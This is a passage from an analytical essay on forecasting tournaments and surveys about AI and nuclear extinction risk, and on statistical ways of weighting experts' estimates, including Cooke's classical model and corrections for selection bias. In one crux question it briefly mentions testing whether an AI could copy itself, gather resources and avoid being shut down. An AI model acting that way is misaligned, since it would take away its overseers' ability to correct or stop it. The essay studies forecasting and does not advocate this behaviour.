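| Experts in other subjects | 44–45 | 8% | 0.19% |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% |
| College graduates | 478 | 10% | 2% |

Nuclear specialists and experts in other subjects had the same median estimate of the probability of a nuclear catastrophe. For a catastrophe by 2030, the nuclear specialists' median was slightly lower, at 1% compared with 1.4% for the other experts.

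Nuclear specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction was almost three times that of experts in other subjects. There were only 13 specialists, so chance could explain much of the difference. If the difference is real, it may come from disagreement about nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. People can agree on how likely a nuclear war is and still disagree about whether anyone would survive the winter. One team noticed that much of the research on nuclear winter came from people who had campaigned for arms control, but couldn't tell whether the frightening models had prompted the campaigning or had come from people who were already campaigning.

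The college graduates had presumably studied nuclear war the least, and they gave the highest estimates. Their estimates are hard to trust, because graduates' estimates of AI risk fell sharply when the question mentioned other improbable events.

People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for others. The Canadian toxicologists showed the same pattern. A general attitude to danger could produce it, but so could a single belief that affects several estimates. For example, some forecasters thought people in remote places would survive almost anything, which is a reason to give lower estimates of extinction from both AI and nuclear war.

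### How the participants came to be there

The organizers recruited superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs forecasting competitions. They found experts by advertising and contacting university departments, research laboratories and organizations that work on existential risk. Williams warns that, because of this recruitment method, the biorisk specialists were not a representative sample.

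About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can, and many of its members consider reducing extinction risk a top priority. If the figure was also 42% among the 29 AI specialists who answered the extinction question, about 12 of them had attended a meetup. If all 12 gave estimates above the group's median of 3%, at most two of the other 17 did, and the median for those 17 could be well below 3%.

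Joining the tournament may also have been a less natural choice for experts than for superforecasters, who already forecast as a hobby. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested that experts who agree to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are probably open to unusual ideas, including that the world might end. The reader proposed checking this by giving all participants a personality test. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

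The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants, possibly including the AI experts, had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, since an AI expert could be someone who makes robot arms. But an employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought that most of the experts had already thought carefully about the topics. According to the tournament's report, the experts ranged from well-published AI researchers to people who studied existential risk at think tanks.

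If Alexander was right, studying the risk explains little of the difference between 3% and 0.38%, because neither group had thought much about extinction from AI. If the effective altruists among the specialists raised the median, part of the difference probably arose because worried people chose to study AI, though some of the effective altruists may have become worried by studying it. Both accounts could be true of different people, since the group was mixed. Selection may also have affected the superforecasters, if those most worried about AI had already left forecasting to work on it.

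### Four months of debate

The institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in a peer-reviewed paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side materially changed the other's views.

The debate may not have been a good test of persuasion. Participants who commented on the announcement described teams of about a dozen people, mostly anonymous, who exchanged written comments. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they no longer remembered the details clearly. Another wanted video calls to find out what assumptions people disagreed about. The teams also had dozens of questions to discuss, so nobody could spend all four months on AI.

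A less flattering explanation from Karger and colleagues is that participants may have looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, particularly on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. If participants had weighed the evidence impartially, months of sharing it should have brought their views closer together. Karger and colleagues also note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, which supports this explanation. These believers also overestimated how worried other participants were.

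People who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of extinction. Among the AI specialists, the top fifth at this task had a median estimate of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the specialists. This is weak evidence for the lower figure, partly because the top fifth was only five people. The makeup of the group could also explain the pattern. More than half of the participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low estimates. Anyone who assumed that others thought as they did would therefore have scored well if their own estimate was low and badly if it was high, whichever estimate was closer to the truth. Hadshar adds that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting one another, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

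Teams debated some questions about pathogens, such as the chance of a laboratory leak. But the organizers feared that discussing how pathogens could cause a catastrophe or extinction might generate dangerous ideas, so they asked about those outcomes only in surveys before and after the tournament. Superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold between the surveys, while the specialists' rose slightly. Perhaps the debates on other questions had convinced superforecasters that extinction is hard to cause. But only 73 of the 89 superforecasters and seven of the 14 biorisk specialists answered the final survey, so dropouts could account for some of the change.

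### Eighty hours on one question

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and one main question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers asked 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it to estimate the probability that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100.

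The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists recommended them.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarize each other's views.

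| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median odds of a catastrophe started at about 333 times the skeptics' and ended at about 208 times. Some of that small convergence had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said that governments and the public had responded to AI risk better than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to pay attention. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

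Alexander had suggested that the tournament's participants needed more time with the arguments. The skeptics now had that time, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarize the other's case well, but their estimates remained almost unchanged.

### What they still disagreed about

Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would take over from humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for skeptics and 2045 for concerned participants.

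Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates were much closer. The skeptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The difference in timing still matters, because people with four centuries to prepare for a danger can do much more about it than people with two decades.

Some skeptics thought that even a hostile AI would struggle to kill people in remote areas. To see how much this explained the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%, so most of the disagreement remained.

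The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

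These estimates reflected different ideas about what counts as evidence. Skeptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, although many said a real demonstration of dangerous behavior would shift their views. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theory and pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many large animals extinct. Both sides thought they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds.

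### Is this evidence of selection?

After 80 hours, the skeptics' median estimate had risen by 0.02 percentage points. If concerned researchers had once thought like the skeptics, and reading the arguments had raised their estimates from 0.1% to 25%, the same arguments should have raised the skeptics' estimates at least part of the way. So the arguments are unlikely to have the same large effect on everyone who learns them.

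The study provides much less evidence about how the people who were already concerned had formed their views. The arguments may have changed their minds years earlier while having no effect on others. The skeptics' responses show only how studying the subject affects people who had not chosen to specialize in it.

Rosenberg and colleagues' choice of skeptics also made a large change less likely. To qualify, people had to have estimates below 1% in a tournament that had already exposed them to months of debate, so anyone those debates had convinced was ineligible.

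Entry selection could explain these persistent differences, but so could different experience, as it may have for toxicologists in industry and universities. A superforecaster who has answered hundreds of questions may have learned that dramatic predictions rarely come true, while a safety researcher may have learned from years of watching AI systems improve faster than expected. Each has good reason to interpret a new argument differently, and reading the same essays for two months won't give either of them the other's experience. Colleagues could also keep the two groups' views apart, since both groups expected to learn a lot from their peers' opinions.

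New data may reduce disagreement more easily than arguments do. A later study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected forecasts before and after participants saw the results of a randomized trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. Once participants knew the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates fell within a notably narrower range, but there has been no equivalent trial for extinction.

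### Who made better forecasts?

Long before the tournament, Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that political experts predicted events in their own specialty no better than experts from other fields did. Later competitions identified superforecasters, whose accuracy persisted from year to year. The forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* concludes from this history that everyone should revise their views on AI risk in light of the superforecasters' low estimates.

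One reply to the post was that other excellent forecasters are much more worried, such as Samotsvety, a group with a strong record on AI-related questions. So skill at forecasting does not by itself lead to a low estimate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, superforecasters and specialists had almost the same overall accuracy. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

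However, the specialists did better on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and in a mathematics competition for high school students.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
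| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. The Olympiad result alone favors the specialists' forecasts by almost four to one. But the four outcomes are not independent, because a general speedup in AI would have raised all of them.

Specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. So the specialists' success on AI may come partly from a general expectation that technology will advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

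The correlations between participants' accuracy on these 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the scores don't show whether the worried or the calm participants' estimates are more credible.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It is due to last three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. AI researchers typically spent much less time on the 2023 survey.

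The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports the panel's April and May forecasts about artificial general intelligence. It defines this as an affordable AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly nonphysical occupation. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

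These dates make it seem closer than the experts thought, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Assuming it happens before 2100, the experts gave a 75% chance that it happens by 2065. By a rough calculation that includes the 20%, they thought it had an even chance of happening by the late 2050s.

Superforecasters also raised their expectations more than experts did. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where the rise of humans counts as a 10. Among those who answered both times, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them in nine months.

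This convergence happened without a persuasion tournament and may be a response to progress in AI. The groups may not have converged as much on extinction. After the 2022 tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered this follow-up survey, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio of the specialists' median to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement remained.

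### Short-term accuracy and extinction

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with deadlines much closer than 2100. In one competition, the average question was open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite later work by Tetlock that found experts could beat simple extrapolation from past frequencies even 25 years ahead, on at least some political questions. The experts were much less accurate at that range than over two years or less. Forecasting to 2100 means looking three times as far ahead, at an event with no past frequency to extrapolate from.

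The tournament's short-term questions also favored people who expected little to happen. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, so a rule that always predicts no change did at least as well as the typical individual participant. The same rule would give human extinction a probability of zero every year. That forecast would be correct until extinction happened, so its good record can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is.

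The people most and least concerned about AI gave similar answers to many of the short-term questions, so the outcomes of those questions can't show which side is right about extinction. Waiting until 2030 won't help much either. The AI specialists gave a 0.02% chance of extinction from AI by then and the superforecasters 0.0001%, so both groups were almost certain that humanity would survive.

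## How to weight respondents by engagement

Someone summarizing AI researchers' opinions to describe what the profession thinks should count every researcher equally, including those who have never thought about extinction. If the goal is instead to estimate how dangerous AI is, people whose answers are likely to be more accurate should get more weight.

*Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) discusses reasons for both equal and unequal weights. Equal weights suit a group whose members must all accept the result, or one in which it is hard to tell who the experts are. Unequal weights make sense when some members are right more often than others. Anyone estimating the risk of extinction from AI cares about accuracy, but has no record of who is right more often.

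### What each method assumes

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues shows roughly how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose the engaged group is 1,113 people with a median of 9%, and the less engaged group is 621 people with a median of 5%. The table averages the two medians in five ways.

| Method | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Less engaged only | 5.0% | Engaged researchers' answers add nothing useful |
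| Equal weight for each group | 7.0% | The two groups are equally biased |
| Equal weight for each person | 7.6% | Everyone's answer is equally informative |
| Engaged researchers count double | 8.1% | An engaged researcher's answer is twice as informative |
| Engaged only | 9.0% | Less engaged researchers' answers add nothing useful |

These results are only illustrative. The medians come from the extinction questions, but the headcounts come from a table about AI's long-run effects. Averaging two groups' medians also doesn't give the median of the combined group. The median for all respondents to the most general extinction question was 5%, well below 7.6%, although the 5% includes people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought.

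Giving each respondent equal weight lets response rates affect the result. Engaged researchers make up 64% of respondents in the table's two groups. If they were twice as likely to answer the survey as less engaged researchers, they would make up 47% of the people invited from those groups. Weighting each group by its share of invitees would then lower the result from 7.6% to 6.9%.

Pollsters routinely make this kind of adjustment for age and sex, because they know the size of each group from a census. There is no comparable data on how much AI researchers have thought about extinction. The adjustment also can't correct for bias within a group. If alarmed people were overrepresented among the engaged respondents, that group's 9% would be too high regardless of its weight.

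The safest option is to report 9% and 5% separately, which requires no assumption about which group is more accurate. But a decision-maker may need a single number, and readers who get two may choose the one they like.

All five results lie between 5% and 9%, and other choices can matter more than the weights. Asking about losing control of AI, instead of extinction from AI in general, doubles the median to 10% and raises the mean from 16.2% to 19.4%. But losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction that way can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general.

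Using the mean instead of the median raises the answer to the general question from 5% to 16.2%, while counting engaged researchers twice raises the result in the table by only half a percentage point. The mean also depends on how the question is asked. When respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, the mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%.

### Self-ratings and reputation

Weighting respondents by self-rated engagement makes sense only if those who rate themselves highly give better answers. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested a similar assumption on 123 experts in medicine, ecology and other life sciences at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand.

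The participants briefly described their experience to one another. Each then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and everyone else would do on a test about their field. The test had five to ten questions, such as estimates of quantities from unpublished experiments.

People's ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with a correlation of 0.85. The match was close even at workshops where most participants were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. Experienced people generally got higher ratings.

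Colleagues' ratings of one another were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 across the workshops, where a negative number means that higher-rated people were more accurate. None of the six correlations was statistically significant.

The ratings may have had some value. Four of the six correlations were negative, and their average, weighted by workshop size, was about −0.18. That correlation would account for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. However, a test of five to ten questions measures accuracy imprecisely, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is.

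Burgman and colleagues did not report how well self-ratings predicted accuracy. The self-ratings nearly matched the ratings people got from their peers, so they were probably poor guides too. In a different setting, Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) asked people to put things in order, such as American holidays by date. They found that self-ratings predicted accuracy less well than a measure of expertise inferred from people's answers.

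Discussion helped accuracy more than reputation did at Burgman's workshops. Average accuracy improved at all six workshops after participants saw one another's answers and most had discussed them. The group's average answer was then usually at least as good as that of its most respected member. But the workshop questions were factual, and months of discussion in the 2022 forecasting tournament hardly changed anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

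Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about a subject, not how well they expected to do on a test. Thinking about a subject could improve forecasts even if reputation doesn't predict accuracy, but giving engaged researchers extra weight requires some evidence of that improvement.

### Cooke's classical model

Performance weighting gives experts weight based on their test results instead of their reputations. In the best-known version, Roger Cooke's classical model, experts answer the questions a decision-maker cares about, along with test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the organizers do or soon will.

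For each quantity, experts usually give a low, a middle and a high value. They should choose the low and high values so that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If an expert does this well, about nine in ten true values will fall inside their ranges.

The model gives each expert two scores. The first is for calibration, or *statistical accuracy*. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If two out of ten true values fall outside an expert's ranges, that probability is about 26%, so the expert may well be calibrated. If seven fall outside, it is about nine in a million. (This is a simplified version. The actual score also takes account of how many true values fall above and below the middle estimates.)

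The second score is for *information*, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. Without it, experts could do well by giving ranges so wide that they were useless. If C is an expert's score for statistical accuracy and I is their score for information, then

weight = C × I if C is at or above a cutoff, and 0 otherwise

The last step is to divide each weight by the total, so that they add up to 1. The usual cutoff is whichever one gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. Three invented experts show how this works:

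| Expert | True values outside range | Accuracy score | Information score | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 of 10 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 | 33% |
| Ben | 2 of 10 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Carl | 7 of 10 | 0.000009 | 3 | 0.00003 | 0% |

Ben gets twice Ana's weight because his ranges are as reliable as hers and more informative. Carl's ranges are the most precise, but they are wrong so often that he gets no weight.

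Real experts can differ as much as Ben and Carl. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies with 4 to 21 experts each. The best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. They reported in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate.

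Performance weighting can therefore discard most of a panel. In 12 of the 33 studies, the commonly used version got exactly the same scores as the best single expert, presumably because that expert had all the weight.

### Does it work on new questions?

Weights chosen to fit a set of test questions should do well on those questions. In 32 of the 33 studies, performance weighting beat equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights. It also beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 earlier studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, and judged the results by the method's own formula.

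To deal with the first problem, Colson and Cooke calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and checked the resulting forecasts on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand.

The combined score for performance weighting was typically 3.4 times that for equal weighting on the original questions, but only 1.4 times on new ones. The gain came entirely from narrower ranges, which made performance weighting about twice as informative. Its statistical accuracy was only about three-quarters that of equal weighting, so a decision-maker mainly worried about overconfidence might prefer equal weights.

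These results still depend on the formula that multiplies the two scores, and Cooke, who developed the method, co-wrote the test. Another team, led by Justin Eggstaff, also used a simpler measure and found that the true value was closer to the performance-weighted middle estimate than to the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. That is less evidence than it seems, because the predictions reused the questions in 62 studies.

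Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, first asked how well the method worked on new questions. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for it across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the sample to 40.

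Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Suppose one expert always gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another always gives it 20%. If half the tosses land heads, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Now remove one toss that landed tails. The remaining tosses include one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives the removed toss a 68% chance of heads and only a 32% chance of tails. If the removed toss landed heads instead, the forecast gives heads only a 32% chance.

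Another criticism is that the tests are too short. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in experts' calibration takes 1,546 judgments, while a typical test has about ten questions. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had not used the public data on experts' performance. Ten questions are enough to identify someone like Carl, but not to rank two fairly good experts.

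Weighting experts may be worth the trouble mainly when some of them are poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to a panel of language models. Equal averaging did about as well as Cooke's method when all the models were good, but was much less reliable when some were poor.

### Test scores and the risk of extinction

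Cooke's method is hard to apply to extinction, because the evidence for the method comes from experts estimating quantities, whereas extinction either happens or doesn't. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, point out that measuring experts' skill at giving probabilities of events takes many more test questions than measuring their skill at estimating quantities.

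Suppose 5% of a set of events happen, and one forecaster gave each event a 5% chance while another gave each 9%. It would typically take about 260 independent questions for the results to favor the first forecaster by 20 to 1, which is more than a 16-minute survey can include.

Questions about AI, like those in the 2022 tournament, may not be independent either. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction to Cooke's score for related questions, but a correction can't supply the missing information.

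Weighting participants by accuracy would probably have made little difference to the tournament's results, because accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The average would have stayed about the same unless a few people had received nearly all the weight.

Without suitable test questions, researchers can look for other signs of skill. Hanea and colleagues weighted people's forecasts by measures of their engagement, prior knowledge, reasoning and willingness to change their minds, among other things. On three sets of data, most of the methods performed very similarly, and most beat a simple average or median. This is some support for modest adjustments, but it doesn't show that engagement is a better measure than the others, or that it helps with questions as remote as extinction.

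### Why more respondents cannot remove a shared bias

Averaging many people's answers removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors they have in common. If everyone in a group has read the same misleading book, surveying more of them won't correct the errors it caused.

Suppose each answer is the truth plus a bias that the whole group shares and an error of the person's own. Let s² be the variance of the individual errors (their average squared size) and t² the variance of the shared bias, which measures how large it is likely to be. If n people answer, the variance of the group's average is

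s²/n + t²

The first part shrinks as more people answer, but the second doesn't. In the 2023 survey, answers to the general extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so we can set s to 23. If t is 3 points, the average of 1,113 people would have a typical error of 3.08 points, and surveying ten times as many would reduce it only to 3.01. Even an unlimited number of respondents would be no more accurate, on average, than 59 people with no shared bias.

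Now take two large groups whose biases are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. With no other information, the combination with the smallest expected squared error gives the engaged group a weight of about

t²(less engaged) / [t²(engaged) + t²(less engaged)]

The weights don't depend on the number of respondents in each group. If the two groups are equally prone to bias, each gets half the weight, even though one is nearly twice as large, and the 2023 medians give a result of 7%. If t is 2 points for the engaged group and 4 for the less engaged group, the engaged group gets 80% of the weight and the result is 8.2%. With those values swapped, the engaged group gets 20% and the result is 5.8%.

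Favoring the more biased group adds more error than favoring the less biased group removes. In this example, weighting the two groups equally gives an expected squared error of 5. Giving 80% of the weight to the less biased group lowers it to 3.2, but giving 80% to the more biased group raises it to 10.4. An 80–20 split is therefore better than an even one only if the person choosing the weights is more than 75% sure which group is less biased.

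The formula doesn't account for a bias that affects both groups. If people who expect AI to end in disaster avoid careers in AI, estimates from engaged and less engaged researchers may both be too low, and no weighting would fix that.

It also doesn't apply when the direction of a bias is known. Such a bias should be subtracted before weighting. Suppose good evidence shows that half of the four-point gap between the engaged group's 9% and the less engaged group's 5% existed before anyone studied the risk, because anxious researchers were more likely to take up the subject. The engaged group would then have started at 7% and the less engaged group at 5%.

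Subtracting 2 points from the engaged group alone would be wrong, because when anxious people join one group, they leave the other calmer than the profession as a whole. With the headcounts above, the two groups together would have started at an average of 6.3%, with the engaged about 0.7 points above it and the less engaged 1.3 points below. The corrected figures are 8.3% for the engaged and 6.3% for the less engaged.

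### Should engaged researchers count for more?

Giving engaged respondents extra weight is justified only if the hasty answers of less engaged respondents share a bias. A researcher who can't remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines has only a few minutes to answer a question about extinction, so they may have no settled opinion and might give a different number the next day. If such answers are too high as often as they are too low, averaging hundreds of them solves the problem. Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, which could arise if, for example, people who know little about a subject pick 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely."

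Engaged researchers may also know things that others don't, either from study or from their own work. AI specialists in the 2022 tournament predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, but predicting whether AI will kill everyone takes more than predicting how fast it will improve.

The main argument against giving engaged respondents extra weight is that too many of them were already worried or found the first arguments convincing. A general rule of trusting the engaged would also apply to philosophers of religion, who are much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God. Anyone who follows the rule for AI but would not raise their own confidence in God's existence to match the specialists' should explain why AI is different.

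A possible explanation is that many specialists in philosophy of religion were believers before they studied the arguments, while nobody has shown that most engaged AI researchers were worried before they thought about AI risk. This is fair, but it means only that we don't know how much selection there is in AI. Selection also doesn't justify using only the less engaged group, since that group is a biased sample too.

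A more practical objection is that people can rate themselves however they like. If a survey announced that engaged researchers' answers would count double, anyone with strong views could claim to have thought about the subject "a great deal." A knowledge test is harder to cheat on, but its results depend on who writes it. Burgman and colleagues, who favor testing experts, ask who should set the tests and which parts of expertise they should cover.

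Current evidence gives little reason to weight engaged respondents much more or much less than others. A reasonable default is to weight everyone equally and also report separate results for the engaged and less engaged.

### What the next survey could ask

A few more questions would make the choice of weights less arbitrary:

- What probability do you give this outcome now, and what would you have said before you first read or heard arguments about it?
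- What first led you to think about it? (Respondents could choose several answers, such as a result in their own work, an argument, a colleague, general worry about technology, or the number of people it could affect.)
- What are the answers to these ten factual questions, five about AI safety research and five about machine learning?
- What range would you give for each of these ten measures of AI progress a year from now?
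- Who employs and funds you? Have you ever worked on AI safety, and if you stopped, why?

The first question relies on memory, so it would give only a rough idea of how many researchers were already worried. It would be better to ask researchers for an estimate when they publish their first paper, then survey the same people every two years. Their reasons for entering the field would help, though imperfectly, to distinguish those who entered because of information they had about the risk from those who entered because of their temperament or what they had at stake.

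The factual questions would show whether people who call themselves engaged know more. Researchers could use Cooke's scores on the ranges, because the ranges concern quantities. To keep the survey short, the organizers could give both to a random part of the sample. They should choose their weights before seeing any answers, so that nobody can suspect them of picking weights to get the result they wanted.

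The organizers should publish the number of people at each level of engagement, including the middle one, and the full spread of their estimates for each version of the question. Readers also need the breakdown by employer, and anonymized individual answers so that they can try other weights.

Finally, the survey's report should show how the results depend on the share of the gap that comes from selection. The table does this for the 2023 medians, using the same correction as before:

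| Share of the gap due to selection | Engaged, corrected | Less engaged, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 8.6% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| 75% | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The calculation assumes that the two groups make up the whole profession and answered at the same rate, that people choose to study the risk because of temperament, not evidence, and that the profession as a whole is neither too anxious nor too calm. If studying the risk would affect everyone's estimates equally, the engaged column estimates what researchers would say if they had all studied it, and the less engaged column estimates what they would say if none had.

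The choice of weights makes no difference if selection explains the whole gap. If selection explains none of the gap, the answer could be anywhere from 5% to 9%, depending on whether studying the risk makes people's estimates better or worse. Giving each person equal weight produces 7.6% in every row, because moving worried people from one group to the other doesn't change the overall average.
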